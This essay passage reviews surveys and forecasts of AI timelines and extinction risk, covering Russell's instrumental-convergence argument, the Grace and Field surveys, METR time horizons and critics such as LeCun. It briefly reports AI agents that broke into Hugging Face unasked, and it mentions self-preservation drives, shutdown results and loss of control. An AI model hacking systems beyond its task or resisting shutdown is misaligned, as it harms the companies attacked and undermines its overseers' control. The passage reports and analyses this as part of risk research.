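Two other results from 2023 favour the sceptics. More than half of respondents (55%) said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding the research. Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Instrumental convergence was therefore the part of Russell's case that researchers found least convincing, although "below even" still allows for a probability of up to 40%.

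### Does the wording raise the numbers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and said that researchers should get funding to do so.

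Part of this criticism can be checked, because the assumption appeared in the question about long-run effects but not in the direct questions about extinction, which referred only to "future AI advances" or to people losing control of future systems. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, the direct questions should have produced lower ones, but they produced slightly higher ones. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least about 10% when asked directly, compared with 38% when told to assume the machines would exist.

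Dietterich's wider complaint is harder to answer, because people asked about extinction may be putting a number on something they have never considered. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk to be nearly a million times lower if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

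Even the dates depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, people asked to name the year in which such machines had a 50% chance of existing gave answers averaging 17 years away. People asked to estimate the probability for a given year gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. The date was 2047 when the question was about automating every task, and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. In the 2024 survey, those dates were 2042 and 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are not.

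Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction when the questions didn't describe how it would happen. Others thought the sample might be biased. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that people with less email and stronger views were more likely to answer. AI Impacts had also received money from organisations in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction.

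There is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. Grace and colleagues paid people to take part, revealed little about the subject in their invitations, and found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so campaigners can't have dominated the sample. But 85% of those invited did not answer, and that figure was 90% in the following round. The researchers also think the latest survey included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

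Other surveys give lower figures. In one from 2022, 36% of researchers who study language with computers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In another, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These results show that a 10% median depends on whom one asks and how, but they don't show that the risk is small.

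### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find the reasons for the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, mostly academics. They rated their agreement with a list of statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several of the statements resembled claims made in the dispute between Russell and his critics.

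| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, academics | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |

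The answers formed two clusters. People who thought of AI as a tool tended to think that they could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who thought of it as an agent tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to want more caution. The first cluster is close to LeCun's position and the second to Russell's. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that majority must include many who saw AI as a tool.

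Those who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his table 37% knew at least a little about it. Either way, most of these experts were unfamiliar with the idea at the centre of the 2019 Facebook thread. Field thinks better explanations would help. They might, but people may also read about safety because they are already worried, in which case explaining the concepts to everyone else would change fewer minds than he hopes.

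The survey has other weaknesses. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The statement about drives for self-preservation is also a poor test of Russell's argument. He claimed that a machine would protect itself without any such drive, so a respondent who agreed with him completely could have rejected the statement.

Researchers still disagree in more recent polls. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%, while others thought the evidence very weak or refused to guess, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

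People inside AI companies have also given high estimates of the risk. Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had helped find an innocent explanation for the shutdown results. He put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

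### Ten years later

Etzioni's ten-year period ended in March 2026 if counted from the survey, or in September if counted from his article. None of the fellows had expected superintelligence by then, and as far as anyone can tell they were right. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom and social skills. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that its new model, Astra, might mark the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, but artificial general intelligence is a lower standard than superintelligence.

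A few researchers disagree. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in the first nine days of October 2026, and 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. On a separate question, 22.3% of answers were that artificial general intelligence already existed, which Cybernews defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

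The fellows' success is only weak evidence of good forecasting, though. Someone who gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years would also have chosen a later band and been just as correct. Nor does their success support Etzioni's conclusion. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent by his definition, so AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent.

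The fellows' longer-term answers look worse. In 2016, only 7.5% expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041. In the Cybernews poll, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years alone, and only 12.7% thought it would take more than 25. The two groups are very different, and AAAI fellows might still be more sceptical than the average author of an AI paper. But forecasts also changed sharply across the surveys by Grace and colleagues, which drew on similar people each time. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to outdo people at every task in 45 years, while those surveyed eight years later expected it in 18.

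Nearly all of that change came after ChatGPT. The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, thirteen years earlier in the next survey and five years earlier in the one after that. Such a large shift in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late or that people overreacted to ChatGPT. Overreaction is plausible, because researchers are not trained forecasters and chatbots impressed nearly everyone. But progress since then has given them little reason to choose a later date.

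In the Inverse interview, Etzioni used a more modest measure to show how far AI had to go, a science test for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds that existing programs routinely failed. In September 2019, a program from his own institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on such a test. Three weeks later, LeCun and Zador published their essay.

Apart from the pronoun puzzles, the canaries Etzioni proposed in 2020 are harder to interpret. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas, and no AI system practises medicine as a doctor does. The reader who summarised his list in *New article from Oren Etzioni* argued that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before companies could widely deploy such cars and AI doctors, so their arrival would be some good news as well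 as a warning. Those solutions might not work for far more capable systems.

The AI100 study, whose 2016 report called superhuman robots probably impossible, has also changed its tone. Its 2026 report says that even five years ago few people predicted where AI would be today, and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The report lists mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. They misjudged the order in which AI would gain these abilities as well as the timing.

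### "Hundreds of years" and "the sex of angels"

In 2015, Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, then said he did not know. Eleven years is too short to refute such a forecast, but one can ask whether progress has been slow enough to make it plausible.

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which barely changes the trend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that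 its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's tasks come mostly from software, where a computer can check the result, and a model that fails half the time is not yet dependable. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on a wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of what people do in their jobs and had experienced workers judge the models' answers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by summer 2025.

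This improvement is steady rather than sudden, and it gives less reason for alarm than METR's curve. If it continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to manage most such tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, though only at the lowest acceptable quality. They chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so their findings don't cover work like plumbing or nursing.

The models do worse at deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the two papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very little evidence, but they fit the complaint that current systems are much better at carrying out work than at judging it.

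These results make "hundreds of years" seem a bad guess for machines that can do most intellectual work. Ng may still have been right in 2015 that the methods of the day would not produce such machines. Engineers needed new designs and far more computing power, and safety researchers could not have learned much of what they need to know about language models before those models existed. But Ng had compared the wait to the wait for Mars to become overcrowded, and it turned out to be a few years.

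LeCun's remark in the 2019 thread about "the sex of angels" is easier to test, because it rested on the claim that nobody at the time had a good design for an autonomous machine. He was probably right about 2019. By 2026 such machines existed, at least on computer networks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out for themselves how to break into a real company, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. A language model trained on long tasks and able to run commands was evidently a good enough design.

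LeCun could reply that it is still not a *good* design, since he thinks language models cannot be made safe or truly intelligent. But his remark about angels was a reason to postpone the argument, and that reason stopped applying within seven years. Russell did not expect such fast progress either. His estimate of eighty years, from the same autumn, was longer than the average answer in any of the surveys by Grace and colleagues on when machines would surpass people at every task.

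### Those who still expect a long wait

LeCun has not shortened his forecast much. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. TVW lists him among those who consider the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. It quotes him as saying the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will shape all the information people receive.

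Many researchers share the technical part of this view. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that artificial general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought existing methods were enough. Some of those who think a breakthrough is necessary must expect it soon, since almost half of the respondents thought such AI already existed or would arrive within two years. LeCun could therefore be right about language models and artificial general intelligence could still arrive soon, if someone finds the missing idea quickly.

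Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in the late summer of 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress dramatically. Those at universities were more sceptical that this would happen. Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress.

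Forecasters who rely on trends mostly expect a shorter wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets, and models based on the growth of computing power, centre on the 2030s. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

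The Forecasting Research Institute makes the most careful case for a long wait. It asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions and later scores their answers. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

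These people have thought about forecasting more than most AI researchers have, and their answers deserve weight. But the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Also, 2050 is only 24 years away, a distance Etzioni would have counted as within the foreseeable horizon in 2016.
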